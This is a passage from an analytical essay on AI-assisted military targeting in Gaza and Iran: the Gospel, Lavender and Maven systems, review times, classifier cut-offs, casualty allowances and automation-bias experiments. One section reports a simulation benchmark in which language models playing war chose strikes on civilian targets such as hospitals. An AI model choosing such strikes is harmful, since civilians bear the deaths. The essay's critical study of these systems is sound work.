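The estimates probably count different things. The 730-fold figure compares a peacetime year with days of war, when analysts have more fresh intelligence and work longer hours. Some of the numbers may include suggested targets that nobody had checked yet.

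The number of these targets that Israel bombed is just as uncertain. Kochavi said the air force attacked half of the 100 a day in 2021, which would be about 550 over the whole war. A commander in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch that built the Gospel, credited data science with 450. WYSU attributes about 200 of that war's 1,500 targets to the Gospel. For the first weeks of the later war, The Washington Post reports a military announcement that the Gospel had helped bomb 12,000 targets. But Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 investigation, told Democracy Now! (2023) that 12,000 was the number the directorate had created. Israel had attacked 15,000 targets by November 10, about 430 a day, compared with 136 a day in 2021.

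The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that the Gospel generates targets by itself. According to the IDF (2024), an analyst must independently examine the basis for each of the system's suggestions, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides on each strike. In November 2023, however, a military spokesperson praised the system for helping to "produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements are compatible if "produce" meant "suggest". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny producing targets on a large scale.

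The military and the anonymous sources mainly disagree about how much checking followed. A source who worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that there was no time to look deeply into a target and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts can be accurate, because people under pressure skip required steps. Nobody has published records that would show how often this happened.

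The Gospel also had a known flaw at the start. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that Israeli analysts had not kept data on the sites they rejected. The developers therefore had many examples of targets but few of things that only looked like targets. WYSU quotes the group's vice president, Blaise Misztal, as hoping the military had since fixed this.

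### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known American figure for targeting speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers and software developers practice finding, checking and firing on targets, first in simulations and eventually with live ammunition. In the first round, an algorithm spotted an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of a base in North Carolina, and a Marine missile unit destroyed it. Passing the target from the algorithm to the missile unit took 743 minutes. The corps later cut this to less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

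*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders then aimed for 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour.

That works out at 3.6 seconds per decision if one person makes them all, or 72 seconds if twenty people divide the work. Decisions to dismiss a target count too, so the goal doesn't imply 1,000 strikes. Vision of Humanity suggests that the United States reached the goal in Iran, because Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. But Cooper didn't say how many decisions were made.

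CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of strikes on Iran. It describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name the earlier campaign used for comparison. By March 11 the total was 5,500. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

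These figures show that American forces could hit that many places, but not how many of the targets were legitimate, how many Maven proposed or how many of its proposals the staff rejected. The pace fell from 1,000 on the first day to about 410 a day until March 11 and 290 a day after that. Planners had had the longest to prepare for the busy first day. Maven helped with those preparations, as did decades of earlier planning, but striking 1,000 targets in a day also requires enough aircraft and missiles.

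Measuring AI's share would require knowing how many targets analysts would have prepared without it, or at least which targets came from software. Even senior Israeli commanders didn't always know which ones did, because their intelligence reports didn't indicate whether a finding came from software or a person, according to The Washington Post.

### Minutes per target

How long anyone can spend checking a target depends on a simple calculation:

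*minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each of them works ÷ targets*

Twenty reviewers working one 12-hour shift each have 14,400 minutes in total. That allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and 2.9 minutes for 5,000. If two people must review every target, each has half as long.

Even a conscientious reviewer can't get around this. With 1,000 targets, each of the twenty reviewers has 50 files per shift, and spending two hours on a doubtful one leaves 12 minutes for each of the others. With 5,000 targets, it leaves less than two and a half minutes. If the reviewer leaves some files unfinished, either they drop off the list and the shortage of reviewers slows the campaign, or they go forward and the people at those addresses bear the risk. Whoever sets the pace and staffing and decides what happens to unfinished files largely determines how careful everyone else can be.

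Supporters of these systems reply that software leaves people more time for judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, as saying that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that was true of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. The new cell has 20 people, so even if Maven did all the collecting, each target would get at most a third as much human analysis as before. This is a rough calculation, since many of the 2,000 must have had other jobs. But the new cell's matching the old one's performance in an exercise, with 1 percent of the staff, is weak evidence for CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor.

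A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain every hasty check, however. Israel's target center had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, and The Washington Post reports that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. If only 30 of those soldiers had vetted targets, on 12-hour shifts, they would still have had about 50 minutes for each of the roughly 430 targets that Israel attacked per day. Yet one Lavender operator, quoted by Vision of Humanity, reported spending 20 seconds on each target. The software may have suggested far more targets than Israel struck, or analysts may have hurried because their superiors counted targets.

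### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A missile battery may not be where it was three months ago, as Feldstein points out, and a launcher that a drone finds at noon may be gone by one o'clock. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) hope to use AI to shorten the American process for planning air sorties, which takes 72 hours. According to Klare, American officials said that fast, continuous strikes in Iran also kept Iranian forces from recovering. Misztal thinks speed also saves lives, because the faster Israel destroys an enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties.

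The need to hit targets before they move is a sound argument for speed, but it doesn't apply to fixed sites such as factories, and at least 1,450 of the American targets in Iran belonged to the industrial base. There can be good reasons to hit fixed sites in quick succession. For example, destroying radars before the bombers arrive protects the crews. But only the firing has to be fast, because staff can check a radar site weeks ahead.

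The war in Gaza gives little support to the idea that faster targeting shortens wars. When The Washington Post published its investigation, the war had gone on for 14 months, and Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 dead, a figure that does not separate fighters from civilians and that the Israeli military disputes. In earlier wars the air force ran out of targets, which must have given the government one more reason to stop. A system that keeps adding targets, as the Gospel does, removes that reason, though the war might have lasted even longer without it.

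Kochavi claimed in the 2022 speech that precise intelligence and firepower had reduced civilian casualties in recent Gaza wars to two for every combatant, compared with seven in other Western wars. His best example was a strike outside Gaza that destroyed ammunition on one floor of a seven-story building, hurt no civilians and left the building standing. Israel carried out such strikes every two or three weeks, sometimes weekly, according to JNS. They are good evidence that Israel can attack precisely at that pace, but not that it can do so at 430 targets a day.

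### Setting a number without choosing a name

In a hypothetical case, analysts have 300 well-documented targets for the next day, and a commander demands 400. The analysts add 100 weaker cases to reach that number. If 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second are mistakes, the list contains 26 wrong targets. Twenty of them are there because of the demand, although the commander has never heard of any of them.

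The commander fails the selection test, because the analysts, or the software that ranked the weaker cases, picked those 20. But the commander easily passes the difference test, since an order for 300 would have kept all 20 off that day's list. The commander also had discretion and could still reduce the number, unless a superior had insisted on 400. Although the commander didn't know any names, he or she could easily have found out how many reviewers there were and read a few of the last 100 files. So the commander decided how many targets to attack and, in effect, how weak the case for attacking them could be, but left the choice of names to others.

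In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against blaming the software for what happened in Gaza. If things go wrong, he argued, it is "because human beings have the wrong rules". A demand for more targets works like one of those rules, even if it isn't written into the rules of engagement.

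The commander could reply that the order was for 400 lawful targets. The US Army wanted its thousand decisions to be "high-quality", and Israeli procedures require an analyst to examine every suggestion. But when the staff can't deliver both the number and the quality, they have to sacrifice one of them. Analysts who expect their superiors to count targets will probably deliver all 400 at the expense of quality.

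## Cut-off scores, accepted errors and civilian casualty allowances

Once software has given everyone in a territory a score, staff who need more targets can lower the cut-off score for the target list instead of searching for more people. A second number, the maximum number of civilian deaths an officer may accept in one strike, determines how many people on the list the air force may bomb at home with their families.

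### From phone records to a list of names

A classifier is software that sorts people or things into groups, here fighters and everyone else. Its makers start with the records of people whom analysts already believe to be fighters. They turn the records into features, which are facts a computer can compare. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) takes some examples of features from a book by the commander of Unit 8200: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months, and moving house often. During training, the software adjusts the weight of each feature until the people in those records tend to score higher than other people. It then scores the whole population with the same weights. The Lavender system reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

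Someone has to choose a cut-off score, and the software flags everyone above it. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains on known fighters and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown, with no confirmed civilians. Human Rights Watch objects that this involves a lot of guesswork. The method can work well if the known fighters resemble the unknown ones, but in Gaza they may not have. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known fighters were probably more senior than most of the men the software was supposed to find.

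### Lowering the cut-off

Sensitivity is the share of real fighters whom the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not fighters but whom it flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters. If a population contains *F* fighters and *N* other people, then

*precision = (sensitivity × F) ÷ (sensitivity × F + false positive rate × N)*

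*N* is usually far larger than *F*, so even a small false positive rate can wrongly put many people on the list.

In an invented example, 500,000 men live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. An officer compares two cut-off scores:

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| False positive rate | 1% | 4% | +3 points |
| Fighters flagged | 24,000 | 27,000 | +3,000 |
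| Others flagged | 4,700 | 18,800 | +14,100 |
| Precision | 84% | 59% | −25 points |

The officer is deciding whether to add 17,100 names, and only 18 percent of them belong to fighters. Each extra fighter therefore brings almost five other men onto the list. Most names on the longer list still belong to fighters, which might reassure a commander, but only because of the names that were already on the shorter list.

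Precision also depends on how common fighters are. If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the higher cut-off would flag 2,400 of them and 4,970 other men, and precision would be 33 percent. A list can therefore become less precise during a war even if the cut-off stays the same, because as fighters die or flee, civilians make up a growing share of the men who remain.

### What the officers said about Lavender

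According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand. They found it 90 percent accurate in identifying people affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved its lists for general use. From then on, the sources said, officers essentially had to treat Lavender's output as an order.

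The number of names peaked at 37,000, a figure The Guardian attributes to four of the six intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine. A senior officer, identified only as B., said that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. B. also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more.

The IDF denies using AI to identify militants. It also told The Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. According to Human Rights Watch, the Unit 8200 officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel had used in Gaza since 2021. The denial could still be accurate about Lavender if the officer was describing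 a different tool.

A New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supports parts of both accounts. Sixteen people described databases, including Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's description. But three officers said some units treated a man's appearance in Lavender as confirmation that he was a militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

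The sources also disagree about dates. One told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army supposedly approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said everyone on those lists went into the tracking systems a few weeks after the war began. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully check such claims without access to the military's systems. In particular, they can't tell how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

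### What "90 percent accurate" could mean

Accuracy often means the share of all classifications that are correct. By that measure, the higher cut-off in the invented example is 98 percent accurate and the lower one 96 percent. A program that flagged nobody would be 94 percent accurate, because 94 percent of the men are not fighters. If "90 percent" meant that Lavender correctly classified nine out of ten fighters and nine out of ten other people, a list for the same territory would contain 27,000 fighters and 47,000 others.

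The figure is most naturally read as precision, because the staff sampled people the system had already selected. On that reading, one in ten people on the list had no affiliation with Hamas. If the sample was 300 people, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 would include 2,500 to 5,000 wrongly marked people.

But a measurement of precision holds only for the cut-off and definition in use when the staff took the sample. The list may have reached 37,000 with a lower cut-off or a broader definition. If so, 10 percent of 37,000 underestimates the number of errors.

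The check also depended on what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. B. took the 10 percent to be people outside the military wing altogether. If the staff counted any affiliation as correct, the share of non-fighters was higher than 10 percent. The staff may also have relied on some of the same records as the software, in which case an outdated entry could have caused the same error in both.

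Errors also arise after a name is on the list. The sample apparently tested whether a name belonged to someone in Hamas, but the air force finds people through their phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom Israel then bombed at home with his family. Suppose 90 percent of the names are right, and in 90 percent of those cases the right man still has the phone. Then only 81 percent of the strikes would be aimed at an operative.

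Some officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person. Angry and exhausted people do make mistakes, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender. They may have been wrong more often than Lavender, but they could not have produced 37,000 names in a few weeks. Even if they had been wrong about 20 percent of 2,000 names, they would have marked 400 people by mistake rather than thousands.

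### Who counts as a fighter

A classifier flags people who resemble its training examples, so whoever chooses those examples decides what kind of person it flags. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers. The source objected that these employees used their phones as civilians do, so the software would learn to flag other civilians with similar habits.

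The choice of labels can also hide errors from anyone checking the results. Suppose the invented territory has 15,000 police officers and civil defense workers who are labeled as fighters. At the higher cut-off, the classifier flags 80 percent of them, or 12,000, along with 24,000 real fighters and about 4,550 other men. Staff who use the same broad definition will report a precision of 89 percent, higher than the original 84 percent. But only 59 percent of the people on the list are real fighters, the same share as when the cut-off was lowered.

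The cut-off and the definition produce different mistakes, although B. talked about them as if they were one setting. Lowering the cut-off means accepting weaker evidence that a man is a fighter. A broader definition can make him a target even when the evidence about him is perfect, so better data wouldn't prevent that mistake.

The IDF says it applies the legal standard, under which a lawful target is a member of an organized armed group or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. Somebody has to turn this standard into a list of names before a computer can use it, and many cases are doubtful. One officer asked whether the list should count someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left it. Another said that soldiers could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. A third said that operatives were normally over 17, but that age was not a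 condition and Lavender marked some minors. Kingsley reports that the military's definition of a target also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and warns that equally broad definitions in training data would put more civilians at risk. It has no evidence that Lavender's makers used those definitions. Still, a technician preparing training data may end up deciding whether a money changer counts as a fighter, a decision that belongs to commanders and lawyers.

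### Language models in a simulated war

Newer planning tools use large language models, which can propose whole courses of action in ordinary prose, so they may have no explicit cut-off that an officer can read or change. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tried to measure from the outside how much civilian harm three models would allow: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

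In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air war. Over 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to bombing a hospital. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets and on "dual-use" targets, such as railways and power plants, that serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall also assigned each of these strikes an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks on similar places in the past ten years. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30, on a refugee camp as 86 and on a hospital as 210.

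All three models attacked civilian targets, LLaMA in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9, although only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at 15 to 17 per simulation, with little difference between models. The average expected death toll of a strike on either kind of target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

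A simulation with six countries and 14 turns allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA used little more than 1 percent of them on civilian targets. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged attacks. The death tolls are Drinkall's estimates, not numbers the models chose. No human officers played the same game for comparison, and all three models are now old. The benchmark is better evidence of differences between models than of what any of them would do in a war. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is in effect choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If so, a purchasing office may set a tolerance for civilian deaths without writing it down.

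### How American forces set a number

Drinkall based the harm scores on a real American practice, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). The NCV was a form of civilian casualty allowance, which is the maximum number of expected civilian deaths for which a strike may be approved at a given level. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines the NCV as the number of casualties an operation could cause without approval from more senior leaders. Those leaders could still approve a strike above that number.

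To apply the limit, staff must first estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Military Times (2016) describes analysts watching hours of video from spy aircraft to learn when people were least likely to be near a target. Human Rights Watch reports that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a computer model compared weapons, fuzes, angles of attack and times of day. A commander could therefore bring a strike under the limit by changing the plan, for example by bombing an office at night.

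The reported numbers varied a lot:

| Campaign | Reported number | How it applied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | The defense secretary personally approved strikes above it | Human Rights Watch |
| Iraq, from 2007 | up to 26 | For some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2008 | 35 | Urban strikes needed approval from outside the command | Drinkall |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | During the troop surge | Military Times |
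| Islamic State, from late 2015 | up to 10 | In certain areas of Iraq and Syria | Military Times |

Against Islamic State, the usual civilian casualty allowance was at first zero. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, recalled that the allowance would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. Planners located seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa but left them alone because civilians lived too close. From late 2015, the Pentagon let the general running the war approve more of the strikes that might kill civilians, partly because waiting for permission let targets escape.

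Politics also affected civilian casualty limits, which varied by country. An op-ed in the Los Angeles Times (2017) explained that the limit in Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government. President Obama promised in 2013 that the United States would strike terrorists only with "near-certainty" that no civilian would be hurt, but PBS reported that the White House did not apply this standard to the bombing of Iraq and Syria.

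An allowance makes sense only if the strike is likely to achieve something, and planners can be wrong about that too. In 2003, American forces made 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of their targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes, which had killed 42 civilians. It blamed hurried casualty estimates and the use of satellite phone locations that were accurate only to within 100 meters.

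### Israel's limits after October 7

In earlier wars in Gaza, Kingsley reports, Israeli officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, a few hours after Hamas attacked, military leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. A senior officer explained that Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon.

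+972 Magazine's sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. B. remembered that it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. According to Kingsley, the military halved the limit from November for low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Senior generals or political leaders approved strikes against a few Hamas commanders, each of which put more than 100 civilians at risk.

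The IDF says it assesses expected harm and military advantage for each target, not by category. But one officer who worked in a target operations room said that under these limits the principle of proportionality "did not exist". The orders Kingsley's team reviewed show what officers were allowed to do. Officers could still refuse a strike within the limit, and the orders don't show how often they did.

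The method of estimating deaths mattered as much as the limit. In earlier campaigns, Israeli staff had often watched a specific building. Now they usually relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each sector with its prewar level:

*estimated people in a building = prewar residents × share of residents still in the sector*

Suppose a building had 40 residents before the war, and phone use suggests that 80 percent of people have left the sector. The model estimates that eight people are inside, so an officer with a limit of ten may approve the strike. But phones also go silent when their batteries run down, and Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. If 30 people are sheltering there, the officer unknowingly approves a strike at three times the limit. Blackouts always lower the estimate, which makes strikes easier to approve.

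The model also did not account for how people crowd together in wartime, and hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. The Israeli military rarely counted the dead afterward, so its officers could hardly tell how far off the estimates were.

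### From a limit per strike to a death toll

An officer applies the allowance to one strike, but the people who set it know that there will be hundreds. Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes on homes, with a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike and an average estimate of six. The toll in any one house is uncertain, but the campaign's forecast is 6,000 deaths. If the estimates are right on average, the strikes are independent and the toll per house has a standard deviation of five, the total will almost certainly be between 5,700 and 6,300. Raising the limit raises the forecast, because officers may then attack houses with more people in them.

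Random errors in the estimates roughly cancel out over 1,000 strikes, but a shared error does not. If the phone model misses half the people present, about 12,000 will die.

In the same example, if precision is 90 percent and every targeted man is at home and dies, the strikes kill 900 fighters, 100 men flagged by mistake and 6,000 other people. The allowance therefore accounts for far more civilian deaths than errors on the list do. Precision still matters for the others in the houses, since 600 of them die in strikes on men who weren't fighters. At a precision of 59 percent, that number rises to 2,460.

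On the night of October 8, the Israeli high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. At 20 civilians per strike, that would have allowed 25 strikes. Israel attacked roughly 430 targets on an average day in the first weeks, so the total would have come to little more than one civilian per target. Military officials told Kingsley that the order was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, thought officers might have read it as a quota. The high command removed the limit two days later. After that, the total depended on how many targets officers could find and approve. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had found in any comparable period elsewhere.

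### Whether setting a number is a targeting decision

The Los Angeles Times op-ed argued that civilian casualties "are a choice". The officers who set the numbers could answer that they didn't choose who would die, because a rule contains no names and someone else still has to judge each strike.

This answer is weak for a cut-off score, because the scores already exist when somebody sets the cut-off. If an officer lowers it from 70 to 60, the new targets are the people who scored between 60 and 70. The officer could print out their names beforehand, so the decision is about those specific people even if the officer chooses not to look.

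That answer works better for an allowance, since nobody can list in advance who will be at home. But the allowance still determines which homes officers may attack. When the limit fell to five, B. recalled, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". Then the limit went up again. A man could be in the same house with the same family on two different days, and officers could bomb it on only one of them. If B.'s account is right, the people who set the limit clearly pass the difference test. They also had the discretion to change the limit within days, could forecast the deaths reasonably well, and had the power to stop the strikes by lowering it to zero.

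The objection is strongest on the selection test. If a rule allows more strikes than the air force can carry out, something else determines who dies. One Israeli officer described putting hundreds of names into a tracking system and waiting to see whom they could kill, so who died depended partly on who went home first. Careful staff can also do much of the selecting themselves. In the Iraqi city of Ramadi, an allowance might cover a single block for a few hours, and American crews sometimes steered a laser-guided bomb away because a civilian had come too close.

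How much the person who wrote a rule decides depends on how many of the permitted strikes reviewers later reject. If reviewers examine each case and reject half, the rule's writer set only an outer limit, but if they reject one in fifty, the writer made most of the decisions that humans made. Armed forces could publish these rejection rates without revealing any targets.

Setting a casualty allowance differs from raising a speed limit, though the rule-makers can forecast extra deaths in both cases. An officer who uses the allowance deliberately bombs a house and expects people in it to die, while a driver who obeys the limit isn't trying to hit anything. So a defender of those who set the allowance can't rely on the fact that nobody thinks legislators choose who dies on the roads.

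The person who makes such a decision need not be senior. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one of +972 Magazine's sources added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system without asking anyone. The officer said this made sense at the time but in retrospect seemed like a serious decision.

Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed numerical casualty cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. Commanders still have to accept or refuse the expected deaths, but without a fixed allowance they may think harder about a strike that would once have been well within it. However, a written limit leaves evidence. Because the Israeli order of October 7 contained the number 20, reporters could later establish what the military leadership had permitted and from what hour.

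## What the final human approval decides

A cut-off score can put a man on the target list, and a casualty allowance can permit a strike on his home, but an officer must still approve the strike. The officer can reject the target or send the plan back for a smaller bomb or a later hour, but rarely adds anyone to the list. So the officer decides which of the nominated people to spare, and the approval step has little effect if the officer almost never refuses.

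An American raid in Syria in 2019 shows how much can depend on the nomination. Special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most American surveillance was focused there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A person made the final decision, but the commander might never have considered the vehicle without the software.

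### What an officer can check, and what refusing costs

An Israeli military official explained the approval process in September 2026, in response to *NAZA*, a documentary in which military witnesses describe the bombing of Gaza. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), the official divides targeting into seven stages. Analysts gather the intelligence, and a second intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Planners choose the weapon and the time. Lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Staff check again just before the strike, and a separate unit assesses it afterward.

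These stages catch different mistakes. In the official's account, only the second intelligence officer is specifically assigned to verify the target's identity, and the planners, lawyers and commander seem to start from that officer's conclusion. They may notice that the bomb is too big or that a school is next door. But if the man in the house is a plumber whom the software misidentified as a militant, they can all do their jobs well and still kill him. The official stressed the commander's independence, saying "Analysts don't sit at his table." That also means the analysts, who know the weak points of the intelligence, aren't there to answer questions.

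How much an officer can check depends on the time available. In 20 seconds, the officer can read a few lines and see that the casualty estimate is below the limit. Finding out whether a phone still belongs to the man on the list may mean listening to recent calls or asking another source, which could take hours.

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that more time wouldn't solve the problem. The paper says that software that produces finished target profiles strips out the context that gives the data meaning, so the officer can't judge whether the person is a lawful target. Villar thinks software that only displays information leaves room for that judgment. The claim about time seems too strong, since an officer with enough time could ask for the underlying records, and a folder written by human analysts also leaves out most of the context. But at least one of those analysts has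 read the intercepted messages, whereas it's possible that nobody has read them when software writes the profile.

An officer also risks more by rejecting a target than by approving one. If an officer rejects a real militant who later kills soldiers, colleagues may well ask why. A mistaken approval is less likely to be noticed, because the Israeli military rarely counted the dead after its strikes. Pressure can also come from the top of government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and he asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets."

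### The reports of 20-second checks

In the best-known account of how long officers took, one of +972 Magazine's sources reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each Lavender target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, B., the senior officer who described Lavender's changing thresholds, said a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds".

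This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. So it missed what B. thought was the most common error, marking a man who had been given an operative's phone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong, citing The Washington Post, where the shortest reported vetting time was three minutes. But the two accounts may describe different staff or different weeks of the war, and units that took a man's appearance in Lavender as confirmation had little left to check. Some officers probably did approve names in seconds early in the war, though nobody outside the military knows how many names they handled this way.

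The military official told i24NEWS that the witnesses in *NAZA* had all worked in the first stage and couldn't know what happened later. The official had not seen the full film, but the objection is fair when applied to casualty estimates, which planners can reduce by changing the weapon or the timing. The objection is a weaker answer to the 20-second report, because +972 Magazine's source was talking about authorizing strikes.

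The official also said that AI neither produces lists of targets nor approves strikes. The Gospel suggests targets, so the first claim is true of it only if suggestions don't count as targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that trained air force and legal officers take part in the decisions.

American officials also describe Maven as an aid to the people who decide. Both governments' claims are about who makes the final decision, and they can be true no matter how little that person checks.

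### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Even an officer with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight gray images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

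| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could be wrong and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, participants who saw a machine's opinion in a text box still changed 65 percent of the answers it disputed.

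These numbers don't carry over directly to a targeting cell. The participants were students and members of the public, the task tested uncertain memories, and Holbrook and colleagues write that it bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The robot's advice was also worthless, so following it could only lower accuracy on average. If the robot had been right 90 percent of the time, people who always followed it would have beaten their own accuracy of 72 percent. The experiments do resemble Gaza in one respect, because the participants never learned whether they had been right.

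Military training may help. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of about the same age who had done it in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. Then an AI system or a human analyst offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

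On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These shares include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated shares were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing.

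Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, and take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure probably overstates that distrust. They counted 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy trials in which cadets received any AI advice, so the total seems to include trials where the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed with it, leaving the cadet nothing to change.

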